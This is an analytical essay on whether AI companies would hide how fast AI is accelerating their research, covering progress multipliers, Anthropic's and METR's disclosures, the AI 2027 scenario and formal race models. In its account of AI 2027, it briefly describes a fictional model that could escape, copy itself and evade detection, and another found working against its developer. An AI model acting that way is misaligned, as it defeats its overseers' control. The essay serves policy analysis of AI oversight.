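# Race avoidance and fear of state takeover as reasons to keep AI acceleration quiet

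## What an AI company can keep quiet, and from whom

AI research automation is the use of AI to do the work of building better AI, such as coding, running experiments and choosing what to try. The leading AI companies now do a great deal of it. According to Anthropic's June 2026 post *When AI builds itself*, the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code added to its codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites similar statements from OpenAI and Google, where AI has some part in nearly all technical work.

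AI companies normally use a new model for their own research before releasing it, and sometimes instead of releasing it. Chan and colleagues point out that this practice, called internal deployment, could let a company automate much of its research without outsiders noticing. They find that current mandatory reporting rules either cover internal use poorly or don't specify which indicators companies must report. Most of what outsiders know about the acceleration therefore comes from what companies choose to disclose.

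The speed-up matters more than an ordinary gain in office productivity because it can compound through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. Anthropic wrote in June that it had not reached the full version, a system that designs and develops its own successor without people. If the loop ran fast enough, it would cause an intelligence explosion, with years of advances arriving in months. Whether it would run that fast depends on whether better AI adds research labour faster than the remaining ideas get harder to find. Economists summarise this balance in a number, r. Once AI does all the research, progress keeps accelerating if r is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. Chan and colleagues quote central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI, but the uncertainty ranges for two of them extend well below 1. Narrowing these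 ranges would take data on how companies split their research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems, and the companies hold that data.

### From a multiplier to a speed-up

AI acceleration is usually measured by the progress multiplier, which comes from *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a scenario about a fictional company whose research accelerates largely out of public view. A multiplier of 1.5 means that one week of work with AI yields as much algorithmic progress as a week and a half without it. The multiplier accounts for the time researchers spend waiting for experiments to finish, so it is much harder to raise than coding speed.

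The multiplier covers only algorithms, meaning better ways of turning computing power ("compute") into a capable model. *AI 2027* estimates that algorithms supply about half of AI progress. The other half comes from using more compute, and better software does not make chips arrive sooner. Suppose a company normally gains five units of progress a year from algorithms and five from compute. With a multiplier of 3, it gains fifteen from algorithms and still five from compute, so its total rises from ten to twenty and it moves twice as fast, not three times. In general, if algorithms supply a share *a* of progress and the multiplier is *m*, the overall speed-up is (1 − *a*) + *a* × *m*.

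Real growth rates give much the same answer. Researchers combine the two sources of progress into "effective compute", which METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, defines in *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) as how many times more computing power the older algorithms would have needed to match the newer model. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that training compute grows about 4.5 times a year and that better algorithms add a gain of about 3 times a year, so effective compute grows about 13.5-fold a year. If AI tripled the pace of algorithmic progress, the yearly gain from algorithms would be 27-fold (3³), and effective compute would grow about 120-fold a year. Because this growth is exponential, the speed-up is measured by how much sooner the same progress arrives. What used to take a year would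 take about six and a half months, a speed-up of roughly 1.8 times. Anthropic informally credits improvements made after the main training run with a further threefold gain each year. If AI tripled the pace of these improvements too, the overall speed-up would be about 2.2 times.

People also dispute how much overall progress speeds up when staff work faster. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that doubling overall progress requires algorithms to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas, so in a simple model their labour has to speed up by about the square of the gain in algorithms, which Cotra puts at four to nine times. Anthropic had estimated that a doubling would take staff gains roughly ten times larger than those it observed. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*,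 a reply from the AI safety group Redwood Research, guesses that a fivefold gain in labour would be enough. The median respondent in Anthropic's staff poll claimed a fourfold gain, which is most of the way to a doubling by Redwood's conversion and a tenth of the way by Anthropic's.

A company can therefore choose among several defensible numbers. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but in the same post called that "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. It also thought the fourfold figure was somewhat high. Two months later, it said publicly that the overall speed-up was less than twofold.

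### What there is to reveal

A company has at least four separate things it could tell or withhold:

- that research automation works at all
- how large the progress multiplier is
- how capable its unreleased models are
- what share of the research AI does.

A company can publish one measure of AI acceleration and keep another private. The share of work done by AI is the easiest to publish, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposed tracking it alongside the oversight of AI agents and the use of compute. Chan and colleagues report that, by Anthropic's count, AI completed 26% of research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. But an outsider who knows that AI does a quarter of the work, or 80% of the coding, still does not know how much faster the company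 is moving, because the slowest remaining step sets the overall pace. At Anthropic, human review became the new bottleneck when Claude began to produce more code than people could read.

The scores of unreleased models reveal more. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could still argue for a single jump, at the model Mythos, with no other change in the rate of progress. The internal models' scores rule out that reading. Anyone who has those scores and their dates can estimate the speed-up even if the company never states it, so a company that wants to hide the multiplier has a reason to hide the models too.

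### Audiences and forms of quiet

An AI company can keep acceleration quiet by withholding, delaying or understating information about it, or by sharing that information only with chosen audiences. Audiences differ in what they could do with the information.

| Audience | What the news could lead it to do |
|---|---|
| Rival companies | Spend more on automating their own research; cut safety work to keep up |
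| Rival states | Back or take over their own AI companies; steal models; threaten to act first |
| The home government | Demand briefings and early access; restrict the company or take control of it |
| Legislators | Summon executives; write reporting duties or speed limits into law |
| Investors | Pay more for the shares, or worry about regulation |
| Staff | Press for caution, resign, talk to reporters |
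| The public | Press politicians for a halt |

A public statement reaches every audience at once, so a company cannot use one to tell investors something without also telling its rivals.

The simplest way for a company to keep AI acceleration quiet is to say nothing, and gaps in the reporting rules leave plenty of room for that. A subtler way is to delay disclosure. A company can publish accurate figures for a model that has already spent months working on its successor, so the figures are out of date by the time they appear.

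Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 is a documented, though mild, case of understatement. It put the speed-up at "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which the company thought more likely too high than too low, but added that a speed-up above two was plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied 1.97. Anthropic's safety policy, as Cotra summarises it, treats a doubling plausibly due to AI as a threshold of "dramatic" acceleration. The public sentence matched the company's best guess but left out its doubt about whether the speed-up had reached two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, and judged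 it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Selective disclosure means telling one audience what the company withholds from others. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, working with internal performance data, staffing figures and about fifteen interviews. They published their conclusion in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. METR had kept the right to tell readers that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them. When a House of Commons committee asked about the redacted material, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, declined to share what METR, a private nonprofit, had been allowed to see. White conceded that this "makes it hard for others to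 verify METR's work".

### Two motives, and what resembles them

The race-avoidance motive is the wish to keep rival companies or countries from speeding up or cutting safety work when they learn how much AI is accelerating a company's research. A rival that hears the research is going three times as fast learns that spending on automation pays off and that it is falling behind. Either lesson could persuade its managers to move staff and compute into automation and to shorten the tests that delay releases. On this reasoning, silence slows the race for everyone, including the company's least careful competitor. Silence also protects the company's lead, so a company that cared only about winning would say just as little, and outsiders would find it hard to tell which motive was at work.

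A company that fears a state takeover wants to stop the government from nationalizing, restricting or halting it. Nationalization means that the state takes ownership or direct command. A security crackdown stops short of ownership but can include access bans, clearance rules for staff, export orders and secrecy orders. Milder powers would worry a company too. Chan and colleagues want policymakers to consider limits on how far capabilities may rise in a given period, and options to pause particular research workloads in data centres. They also warn that a badly designed mechanism could let a government slow every company except a favourite. An executive who expects such treatment has a reason to withhold information from officials, or to brief them early and privately in the hope of influencing what they do. The two motives therefore lead companies to keep secrets from different audiences,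 since a company that fears only a race can tell its own government everything, provided the government keeps the secret.

Ordinary trade secrecy can look like race avoidance or fear of state takeover, but its purpose is to protect methods. A rival could immediately use a stolen technique that halves the cost of training, whereas learning that a competitor's multiplier is 3 would only give it a reason to look for such a technique. In practice the method and the number are hard to separate, because the evidence for a speed-up includes experimental results and the scores of unreleased models, and some of that evidence shows how the company works. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That wording could apply to a method or to an alarming number, and White also cited commercial sensitivity. Anthropic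 did let METR publish the number, so trade secrecy probably explains these redactions better than a wish to hide the acceleration.

AI companies also have a strong incentive to exaggerate, because rapidly accelerating research makes a company worth more to investors and attracts ambitious researchers. When Anthropic published its June account, it was worth almost $1 trillion and was preparing to go public (Fortune, 2026). In its filing for the share sale, it then told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration (quoted by Cotra). Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, accused the big AI companies of jumping on a recursive self-improvement "hype train" (quoted in Scientific American). The caveats Anthropic attached to its own figures are hard to explain as pure salesmanship. Still, the company has reasons both to understate and to overstate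 its numbers, so an outsider cannot assume that the true figure is at least as high as the published one.

By late 2026 it was no longer a secret that AI was accelerating AI research. Anthropic had said that AI was speeding up its work, and in September OpenAI had published what Fortune (2026) called an unusually granular picture of its own automation. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief of Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The size of the acceleration was less clear. METR's assessment put Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks at around twice its earlier rate and tentatively credited most of the gain to AI. But the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the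 benchmarks are analysed, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, and it drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included.

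## Secret acceleration in AI 2027, and whether it could happen

By late 2026 outsiders had at least a rough estimate of how much AI was speeding up one leading company. In *AI 2027*, the scenario that introduced the progress multiplier, the public never gets such an estimate. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published the scenario in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which is three to nine months ahead of its competitors. OpenBrain trains a series of models, Agent-1 to Agent-4, to be good at AI research, and uses each one to help build the next. From January 2027 it keeps its best model to itself, and by September its algorithms are improving about fifty times as fast as they would without AI.

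AI 2027 draws on trend lines, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, but every event in it is made up, including who finds out what. It is therefore an illustration rather than evidence. It describes the part up to the end of 2026 as much better grounded than the rest, and says the events of 2027 could plausibly run up to five times slower or faster. The scenario is still useful because it puts a number on the acceleration at each stage and describes who knows about it, so a reader can check whether the secrecy is believable.

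### Who knows what, month by month

| Date | Multiplier | American public | White House | Allies | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 1.5 | Can use Agent-1 | Has OpenBrain's word that Agent-1 refuses malicious requests | Can use Agent-1 too | Steals algorithmic secrets |
| January–February 2027 | 3 | Does not know what Agent-2 can do | Gets a presentation on Agent-2 | Know no more than the public | Has spies inside OpenBrain; steals Agent-2 |
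| March–May | 4 | Still underestimates the pace | President sees an early version of Agent-3 | Britain gets no access | Gets algorithmic secrets from one remaining spy |
| June–July | 10 | Hears in July that OpenBrain has achieved AGI; gets Agent-3-mini | Backs OpenBrain against calls to slow it down | Get the public version | Puts the stolen Agent-2 to work |
| August | 25 | Argues over what Agent-3-mini means | Draws up contingency plans | The closest get limited access to Agent-3 | Knows Agent-3's design and the plans for Agent-4, then loses its last spy |
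| September | About 50 | Has not heard of Agent-4 | Grows nervous about the pace | Have seen only obsolete models | Is two months behind |

AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do every kind of mental work at least as well as the best people.

In *AI 2027*, little is secret in 2026. When competitors match an older OpenBrain model, the company publicly releases Agent-1, which is making its own research 50% faster. The secrecy begins with Agent-2. The annotated edition of *AI 2027* estimates that 200 people at OpenBrain, which had roughly 3,000 employees a year earlier, and 50 in the federal government know that model's full capabilities. Of the 200, 140 work on making the models more capable and 10 work on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend.

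Several insiders also spy for China, often under coercion. In February China steals Agent-2's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone with enough chips run it. China then has Agent-2 five months before the American public can use anything as good. Chinese intelligence was already planning such a theft in mid-2026, before OpenBrain had hidden any model. OpenBrain's later silence therefore doesn't calm China, the only foreign rival that matters in the story.

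America's allies learn much less than China does. OpenBrain had agreed to share its models with the British government's AI testing institute before deployment, but the agreement covers only external deployment, so it doesn't apply to models that OpenBrain uses solely for its own research. Chan and colleagues found much the same gap in real reporting rules.

In AI 2027, even officials who get the briefings are slow to react. While AI only doubles or triples the pace of research, they find it "easy to dismiss as the equivalent of hiring good personal assistants." They take the intelligence explosion seriously in August, when AI makes research 25 times faster. If real officials behaved this way, a company that feared their reaction could safely have told them the truth when AI was only doubling or tripling the pace. Its reasons to fear their reaction would be strongest later, when it was also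 concealing the most progress.

Competition leads OpenBrain to disclose some of its progress. By July the trailing American companies have released models close to what OpenBrain had in January, and they are lobbying for regulation to slow OpenBrain down. The President sides with OpenBrain, which responds to its competitors by announcing AGI and releasing Agent-3-mini, a model that is weaker than Agent-3 but costs a tenth as much. The public now knows roughly what the technology can do, but not that OpenBrain's algorithms are improving ten times as fast as before.

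The rest comes out through a leak. In September OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is working against the company and asks to shelve it. The company's leaders are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent, the Chinese competitor, is only two months behind. In October a whistleblower gives the team's memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, and European leaders accuse the United States of creating a rogue AGI and demand a pause. The White House sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and executives to manage OpenBrain jointly. It also considers replacing the chief executive, but backs down when employees protest. Then it tells the public that OpenBrain used to be out of control and that the government has fixed this, although dozens of government officials had known about Agent-2 since January.

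The story splits at this point. In one ending the committee votes six to four to keep using Agent-4, and in the other it votes six to four to slow down.

### Danger, briefings and the offer of nationalization

OpenBrain cites danger as its reason for not releasing Agent-2. Its safety team has found that the model, if it escaped, might be able to copy itself onto other servers and evade detection. *AI 2027* puts the words "dangers" and "responsibly" in scare quotes here, and adds that the company wants to concentrate on internal research anyway. A footnote gives more routine reasons: further training is still improving the model, and companies often take a few months to release a model after getting the internal results, partly because of safety testing.

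OpenBrain's behaviour in July suggests that danger was not the deciding reason for withholding Agent-2 in January. Outside testers report that Agent-3-mini, with some extra training, could help amateurs make a biological weapon, and the company releases it regardless. The release is partly defensible because users find it extremely hard to get round the model's safeguards while it runs on OpenBrain's own servers. But the main change since January is that competitors have caught up. An outsider in January could not have told whether the company was being cautious or wanted to keep a valuable tool to itself. Danger is also a much weaker reason to withhold the multiplier than to withhold the model. OpenBrain could have withheld Agent-2 and still told the public that its research was going three times as fast.

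In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain does tell the executive branch, because the executive is basically the only actor that can stop it, and might find out anyway and be displeased. A footnote dismisses Congress and the courts as too slow, too divided or deferential to the President, and too far out of the loop. The White House can also help the company by cutting red tape, assisting with security, overriding state laws and perhaps slowing down competitors. OpenBrain benefits from this in July, when the President protects it from the regulation its rivals want.

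Nationalization comes up at the February presentation. A staffer writes the President a memo with options from business as usual to full nationalization. His advisers, who are tech industry leaders, tell him that nationalization would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs," and he settles for stricter security terms in OpenBrain's defence contract.

OpenBrain still gradually loses much of its independence. Military and intelligence staff join its security team after the theft. By May everyone who works on its models needs a security clearance, and in August the government orders it to restrict its internet connections further. The Oversight Committee follows in October. Most of these changes are security measures, and no one has bought or seized the company. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, expects something similar to happen to real companies. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*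 (2025), which gives only his own opinions, he does not predict full nationalization but thinks AI companies will end up in the same category as uranium miners. He expects the government to step in because of hacking, since AI is improving quickly at coding and a hacker needs no laboratory.

The government's harshest plan for American companies spares OpenBrain. In August officials consider using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the President direct private industry for national defence, to take the trailing companies' datacenters and give them to OpenBrain. This would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. AI 2027 expects a huge legal and political fight if the other chief executives resist, and suggests that the government might offer them a place in the project to win their agreement. In the slowdown ending the President carries out the plan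 and shuts down the AI projects of the five companies trailing OpenBrain.

The company with the most to fear from seizure is therefore one that has fallen behind. An executive who believed this would want the President to think the company was moving fast. Fear of a takeover would then push companies to exaggerate their acceleration to the White House, whatever they told everyone else.

### The motives stated outright

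The scenario leaves OpenBrain's reasons for secrecy mostly implicit. Kokotajlo states them in an essay from the same month, *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He predicts that the leaders of any AGI project will try to keep it secret for some months while they use it to automate their research. He expects them to fear public backlash, general chaos, and "competitors racing harder to catch up." Privately, they might also fear that someone will shut them down or slow them down.

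The word "privately" matters because a company can publicly admit to wanting to avoid a race, which sounds responsible, but can hardly announce that it is hiding its progress from the government. If Kokotajlo is right, outsiders can infer very little from the absence of such announcements by real companies.

Both fears can also be public-spirited. Executives might think that rivals who heard of an intelligence explosion would risk everything to catch up, because the winner could gain a permanent advantage. They might also think that a government in sole control of very powerful AI would use it to escape democratic limits. Kokotajlo's worry about power applies equally to the company. A secret project would give a few executives and officials unprecedented power, and he doubts that even well-meaning people would resist the temptation to abuse it.

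Kokotajlo guesses that a frontier capability typically exists for three to nine months before its developer announces it to the public. In the scenario, OpenBrain has an AI coder better than any human in March and announces AGI in July, which fits this range. Kokotajlo offers no data for the estimate, and he expects AGI projects to try for a longer delay.

The same delay hides more progress as research speeds up. Suppose a company waits three months to announce a capability. With a multiplier of 3, its algorithms improve during that time by as much as they would have in nine months at the old pace. With a multiplier of 10, they improve by two and a half years' worth, and a nine-month delay would hide seven and a half years' worth. Overall progress speeds up less. If algorithms account for half of it, a multiplier of 10 makes the company 5.5 times as fast, and a delay of three to nine months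 hides between about 16 months and four years of ordinary progress. These are upper estimates, because the company would eventually run out of easy improvements. Still, a delay that is harmless at a multiplier of 1.5 could leave the public years behind at 10.

Kokotajlo expects the company to tell the President its secret, even if its leaders are complete megalomaniacs. On his account, they do so because they fear a takeover, even though the President could order one. If they didn't tell him and an employee spoke out, the White House might become alarmed and shut the project down. But if the President already knows, and the company has told him that the technology must be kept out of Chinese hands, he will see the employee as a traitor. He will also lack the expertise to judge the company's safety claims, and he will hesitate to bring in many outside experts because each of them could leak.

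His historical example is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. It worked hard to stay hidden from Congress, partly for fear of losing its funding, and Stalin ended up knowing more about it than Congress did. Kokotajlo expects the same pattern with AGI, which is one reason he no longer thinks silence slows the race and now wants public reporting. An obvious weakness of the analogy is that the Manhattan Project was a wartime government programme and never had to raise money from investors, sell a product or compete for staff.

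### What AI researchers expect

Kokotajlo and Alexander both worked on *AI 2027*, so their essays do little to corroborate it. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) offers more independent opinion, from interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and five came from elsewhere in industry and from nonprofits.

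Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models that can speed up AI research for internal use. Four expected public release, and six thought it would depend on things like the company's culture or what the government did. The paper's abstract reports that 17 of 25 expected such systems to be "increasingly reserved for internal use" at companies or governments. This broader wording may explain some of the difference, but the paper doesn't reconcile the two figures. The lower one is safer to rely on because the paper shows how it breaks down.

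Even the lower number could be too high for the field as a whole. Most of the 182 people invited did not take part, and ten of the 25 participants were found through personal networks and recommendations. People who agree to spend an hour discussing intelligence explosions probably take them more seriously than their colleagues do. The interview plan also had a question about *AI 2027*, with a summary for anyone who had not read it, before the one about internal use, so some participants may have been thinking of OpenBrain when they answered.

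Participants in 12 interviews cited competitive advantage as a reason not to release a model that speeds up AI research, because it would speed up competitors' research too. In ten, they cited limited compute, since chips that serve customers cannot also run experiments. One former company researcher guessed that $100,000 of compute might do the work of $1 million in researchers' salaries, in which case a company would earn more by using the model than by renting it out. In six, participants raised security worries, such as outsiders misusing a released model or copying it by training their own on its answers.

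This list does not include fear of the state. When participants mentioned the government, they mostly expected it to stop a company from keeping such a system to itself. This came up in seven interviews, and one researcher at a leading company thought that "the FBI would raid them." Kokotajlo, by contrast, expects the White House to help keep the secret. The two predictions may differ mainly in whether they assume the company has gone to the President first.

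The first reason, competitive advantage, can also look like race avoidance but mostly isn't. The participants worried that rivals would get hold of the tool, whereas race avoidance is about how rivals would react to the news. A company can keep a model internal and still publicize it. The participants generally used "internal" to mean withheld from public or commercial release, not necessarily from government agencies. Field and colleagues therefore give some support to the prediction that the best research models will stay inside companies, but much less to the prediction that companies will hide how fast they are progressing.

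### What would give the secret away

Money is the most obvious obstacle to secrecy. Financial pressure was the most common reason that participants gave Field and colleagues for expecting public release, and it came up in ten interviews. A startup founder said that the companies need "another $20 billion every year" from investors, and thought that holding a model back was too expensive. OpenBrain has the same problem in *AI 2027*. It earns $35 billion in 2026 and spends $40 billion on compute alone, so it needs outside money.

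A company could get round this for a while by selling a weaker model and keeping the stronger one to itself, as OpenBrain does with Agent-3-mini. One of the PhD students whom Field and colleagues interviewed expected companies to do this routinely, by training cheap models on the answers of an expensive one that they never release. Investors who see revenue growing may not ask whether the company has a better model. Alexander argues in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that companies will release few new models during an intelligence explosion, because they would rather spend the resources on going faster. If the explosion lasted less than a year, a company might need to raise money only once during it, or not at all. Government money could replace investors' money, but then more officials would know the secret.

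Staff make secrecy harder today than they would later. Companies publicise their successes partly because researchers want to work somewhere famous, and people who change jobs take what they know with them. Both pressures weaken as AI takes over the work. In the scenario's March 2027, OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 of the best human coders working at thirty times normal speed, and it no longer needs to recruit programmers. Losing some employees to the clearance rules hardly slows it down. A project that once needed thousands of people who understood it might need a couple of hundred.

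A secret project would still need human researchers. In AI 2027, removing the remaining humans in June 2027, when OpenBrain's research multiplier is 10, would halve the pace of its research. Some of the people who stay will have doubts about the project, and those who check its safety will have the best evidence for those doubts. In the scenario, the existence of Agent-4 stays secret for about a month.

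A leak also has to convince people. Companies, investors and enthusiasts have made large claims about AI for years, so an employee who posted without evidence that research was going ten times as fast would sound like more hype. Public exaggeration therefore helps to hide a real acceleration, even if no one intends it to. The *New York Times* story in the scenario has more effect than such a post would because it rests on an internal memo and test results.

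Datacenters are too big to hide, but observing them reveals little about the multiplier. A satellite image shows how large a site is and roughly how much power it could use, but not whether the chips inside are serving customers or running research agents. An analyst who knew a company's total compute and customer traffic could estimate how much compute was left over, and a large unexplained remainder would be suspicious, but the company holds both figures. Most of the construction would also come before the acceleration, so there might be no sudden building boom to notice.

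Secrecy would be much harder if the strongest models had to learn continuously from millions of customers. Kokotajlo concedes this, but he expects that a company could train AGI in the next few years without that kind of learning, though he says he would be glad to be wrong.

Acceleration is hardest to hide from foreign intelligence services and close competitors. Participants in three of the interviews by Field and colleagues doubted that companies could hold on to an advantage by keeping models internal, given espionage, job changes and the chance that others would make the same discoveries. Competitors could also reach a similar speed-up on their own, so a company whose multiplier has just reached 3 will assume, without a spy or a leak, that a competitor of similar strength is somewhere near 3. Silence hides most from rivals when a company is far ahead, and AI 2027 assumes that OpenBrain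 leads by several months.

Together, these obstacles make it very unlikely that the acceleration could stay secret for years. Keeping it from the public and most of Congress for some months looks feasible once AI does most of the research. These groups could force a company to slow down by political means, and they have the fewest other ways of finding out. Secrecy would work much less well against China or a close competitor, so it is better suited to avoiding public and political interference than to avoiding a race.

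So far, the scenario has been more accurate about speed than about secrecy. OpenBrain is moving about twice as fast overall by January 2027, when its multiplier reaches 3. METR's estimate for Anthropic was already close to that speed-up in October 2026, though with wide uncertainty. But Anthropic let METR publish the number, whereas OpenBrain at that stage tells only insiders and officials. This is a weak test of Kokotajlo's forecast, because the pressures he describes should grow with the multiplier. In October 2026, Anthropic still depended on people to review its models' code, and it was about to sell shares to the public.

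## When news of a speed-up makes rivals race harder

A company that keeps quiet to avoid a race assumes its rivals would race harder if they knew how fast it was moving. But a rival that learns it is hopelessly behind could give up, and one that learns it is level could propose a truce. A rival's response depends on what the news changes for it. The news can change whether AI research automation looks worth trying, who seems to be ahead, how much there is to win, and how many others join in.

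Most simply, news of a speed-up proves that automation works, which can persuade a rival to invest in it even if the news reveals no technique. In a 2011 paper on information hazards (harms that true information can cause), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described ideas that are dangerous even without technical detail, such as the idea that nuclear fission could power a bomb. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) notes that even a proof of concept can attract more competition, which gives states a reason to hide one. But this effect had mostly worn off by late 2026, when only an unexpectedly large multiplier could still have surprised the leading companies.

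Rivals also learn from news of a speed-up whether they are ahead or behind. The effect is harder to predict, because a company that learns it is behind might cut its safety tests or stop trying to win. Most formal models of races concern this effect.

The news can also raise the perceived prize. If automation leads to a century of technological progress within a decade, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* forecasts, the runner-up loses far more than market share. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a statement by President Trump: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A competitor who believes that will accept more danger to avoid losing.

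Finally, good news about AI attracts investors and governments. Rendall and colleagues observe that improvements in AI raise investment in AI companies, so announcing a speed-up could also bring money to the announcer's competitors. Governments can join the race without such news. In 2024 a US congressional commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, before any company had published a large speed-up. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, so news of a speed-up could still provoke its government to join.

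These effects call for different kinds of secrecy. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom similarly treats openness as a set of separate choices. Openness about safety methods and goals looks good on balance, but openness about source code, science "and possibly capability" could tighten the competition around the time advanced AI arrives. The runner-up could get so close that the leader would lose the race by using any safety method that takes time or reduces performance. In slides from the same year, Bostrom (2017) explains that openness reduces the gap between the leading developer and the others. This applies most directly to methods, which rivals can copy. Bostrom is right to hedge about capability with "possibly", because a published speed-up multiplier narrows the gap only if it makes rivals try harder.

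### A race in which safety costs speed

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a simple model of how knowledge changes a race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *m*, with every value equally likely. Each then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins.

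The winner's AI works with probability *s*. Otherwise it causes a disaster that harms everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A larger *m* means that ability matters more relative to corner-cutting.

Suppose first that two teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. They choose the same safety level and each wins half the time. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/*m*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*), or *se*, so the team gains ε*se*/*m*. The price is that its AI is now slightly more likely to fail in the half of cases that it would have won anyway, which costs ε/2. The team stops cutting corners when the gain equals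 the cost:

*s* = *m*/(2*e*), or 1 if that is smaller.

With *m* = 1 and *e* = 0.8, both teams choose a safety level of 0.625, and the risk of disaster is 37.5%.

Now suppose that both teams know both capabilities, and that the leader is ahead by *d*. To overtake, the laggard has to set its safety just below *s* − *d*, where *s* is the leader's level. Winning that way is worth *s* − *d* to the laggard, and letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The laggard therefore holds back as long as *s* is no higher than *d*/*e*. The leader chooses exactly that level, because it is the most safety it can afford without tempting the laggard to overtake:

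*s* = *d*/*e*, or 1 if that is smaller.

With *e* = 0.8, a lead of 0.4 lets the leader be half safe, and a lead of 0.1 leaves an 87.5% risk of disaster. Two random capabilities are more often close together than far apart, so dangerous races are more common. For *m* at least as large as *e*, the average risk under complete publicity is 1 − *m*/(3*e*) + (*m* − *e*)³/(3*em*²), which comes to 58.7%, compared with 37.5% under complete ignorance. But in a quarter of races the lead exceeds 0.5, and the leader then takes more care than it would have in ignorance.

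In a middle condition, each team knows its own capability but not its rival's. A team with capability *x* then chooses *s* = *x*/(1 + *e*), so weaker teams take more risk than stronger ones. The winner's capability averages two thirds of *m*, and with the same numbers the risk is 63%, slightly higher than under full publicity.

The paper's formulas give these risks of disaster for other values:

| Enmity (*e*) | Range of capability (*m*) | Nobody knows anything | Each knows only itself | Everyone knows everything |
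|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 | 0% | 52% | 35% |
| 0.8 | 1 | 37.5% | 63% | 59% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.8 | 2 | 0% | 27% | 35% |

### Which comparison fits an AI company

Most of the information hazard that Armstrong and colleagues describe comes from teams learning about themselves, so it is a weaker argument for keeping quiet than it first appears. They assume that teams start out without this knowledge because AI developers knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. That was reasonable in 2013. A company that measures its own multiplier every month knows much more, though the wide range of METR's estimate for Anthropic shows that some uncertainty remains.

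A company that knows roughly how capable it is chooses between the last two columns of the table, where the case for silence is much weaker. At *e* = 0.8, publicity is slightly safer until *m* passes about 1.54, and secrecy is safer beyond that. Secrecy does better at high *m* because a race between secretive teams is dangerous only if even the winner is weak, so both teams must be weak. A public race is dangerous whenever the two teams are close, which happens more often.

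The model also assumes that the team with the best score always wins, that every unit of safety costs a unit of speed, and that each team chooses once and cannot respond to what the others do. In the model, publicity reveals every team's capability at once, whereas a company that announces a speed-up reveals only its own. The news also doesn't change any team's capability, the size of the prize or the number of teams, so the model covers only the effect of rivals learning who is ahead.

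The other effects can be added by changing the inputs, and they all favour silence. With two secretive teams, *m* = 1 and *e* = 0.8, the risk is 63%. If the teams publish their capabilities and nothing else changes, the risk falls to 59%. If they also conclude from the news that losing would be as bad as a disaster, *e* rises to 1 and the risk to 67%. If the news instead attracts a third team of the same kind, the risk is 69%. On these numbers, the reason to keep quiet is to avoid raising the perceived stakes or attracting newcomers. Hiding who is ahead from a rival that is already racing achieves little and may do harm.

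### How much luck there is

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the team with the higher score wins, however small its margin. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax this assumption and find that the harm from publicity depends on it. They model states competing for a dangerous military technology and add a decisiveness parameter, *q*, which measures how reliably a lead turns into victory. A state whose performance is ahead by *L* wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*qL*)). The race is a coin toss when *q* is zero and approaches the earlier model as *q* becomes very large.

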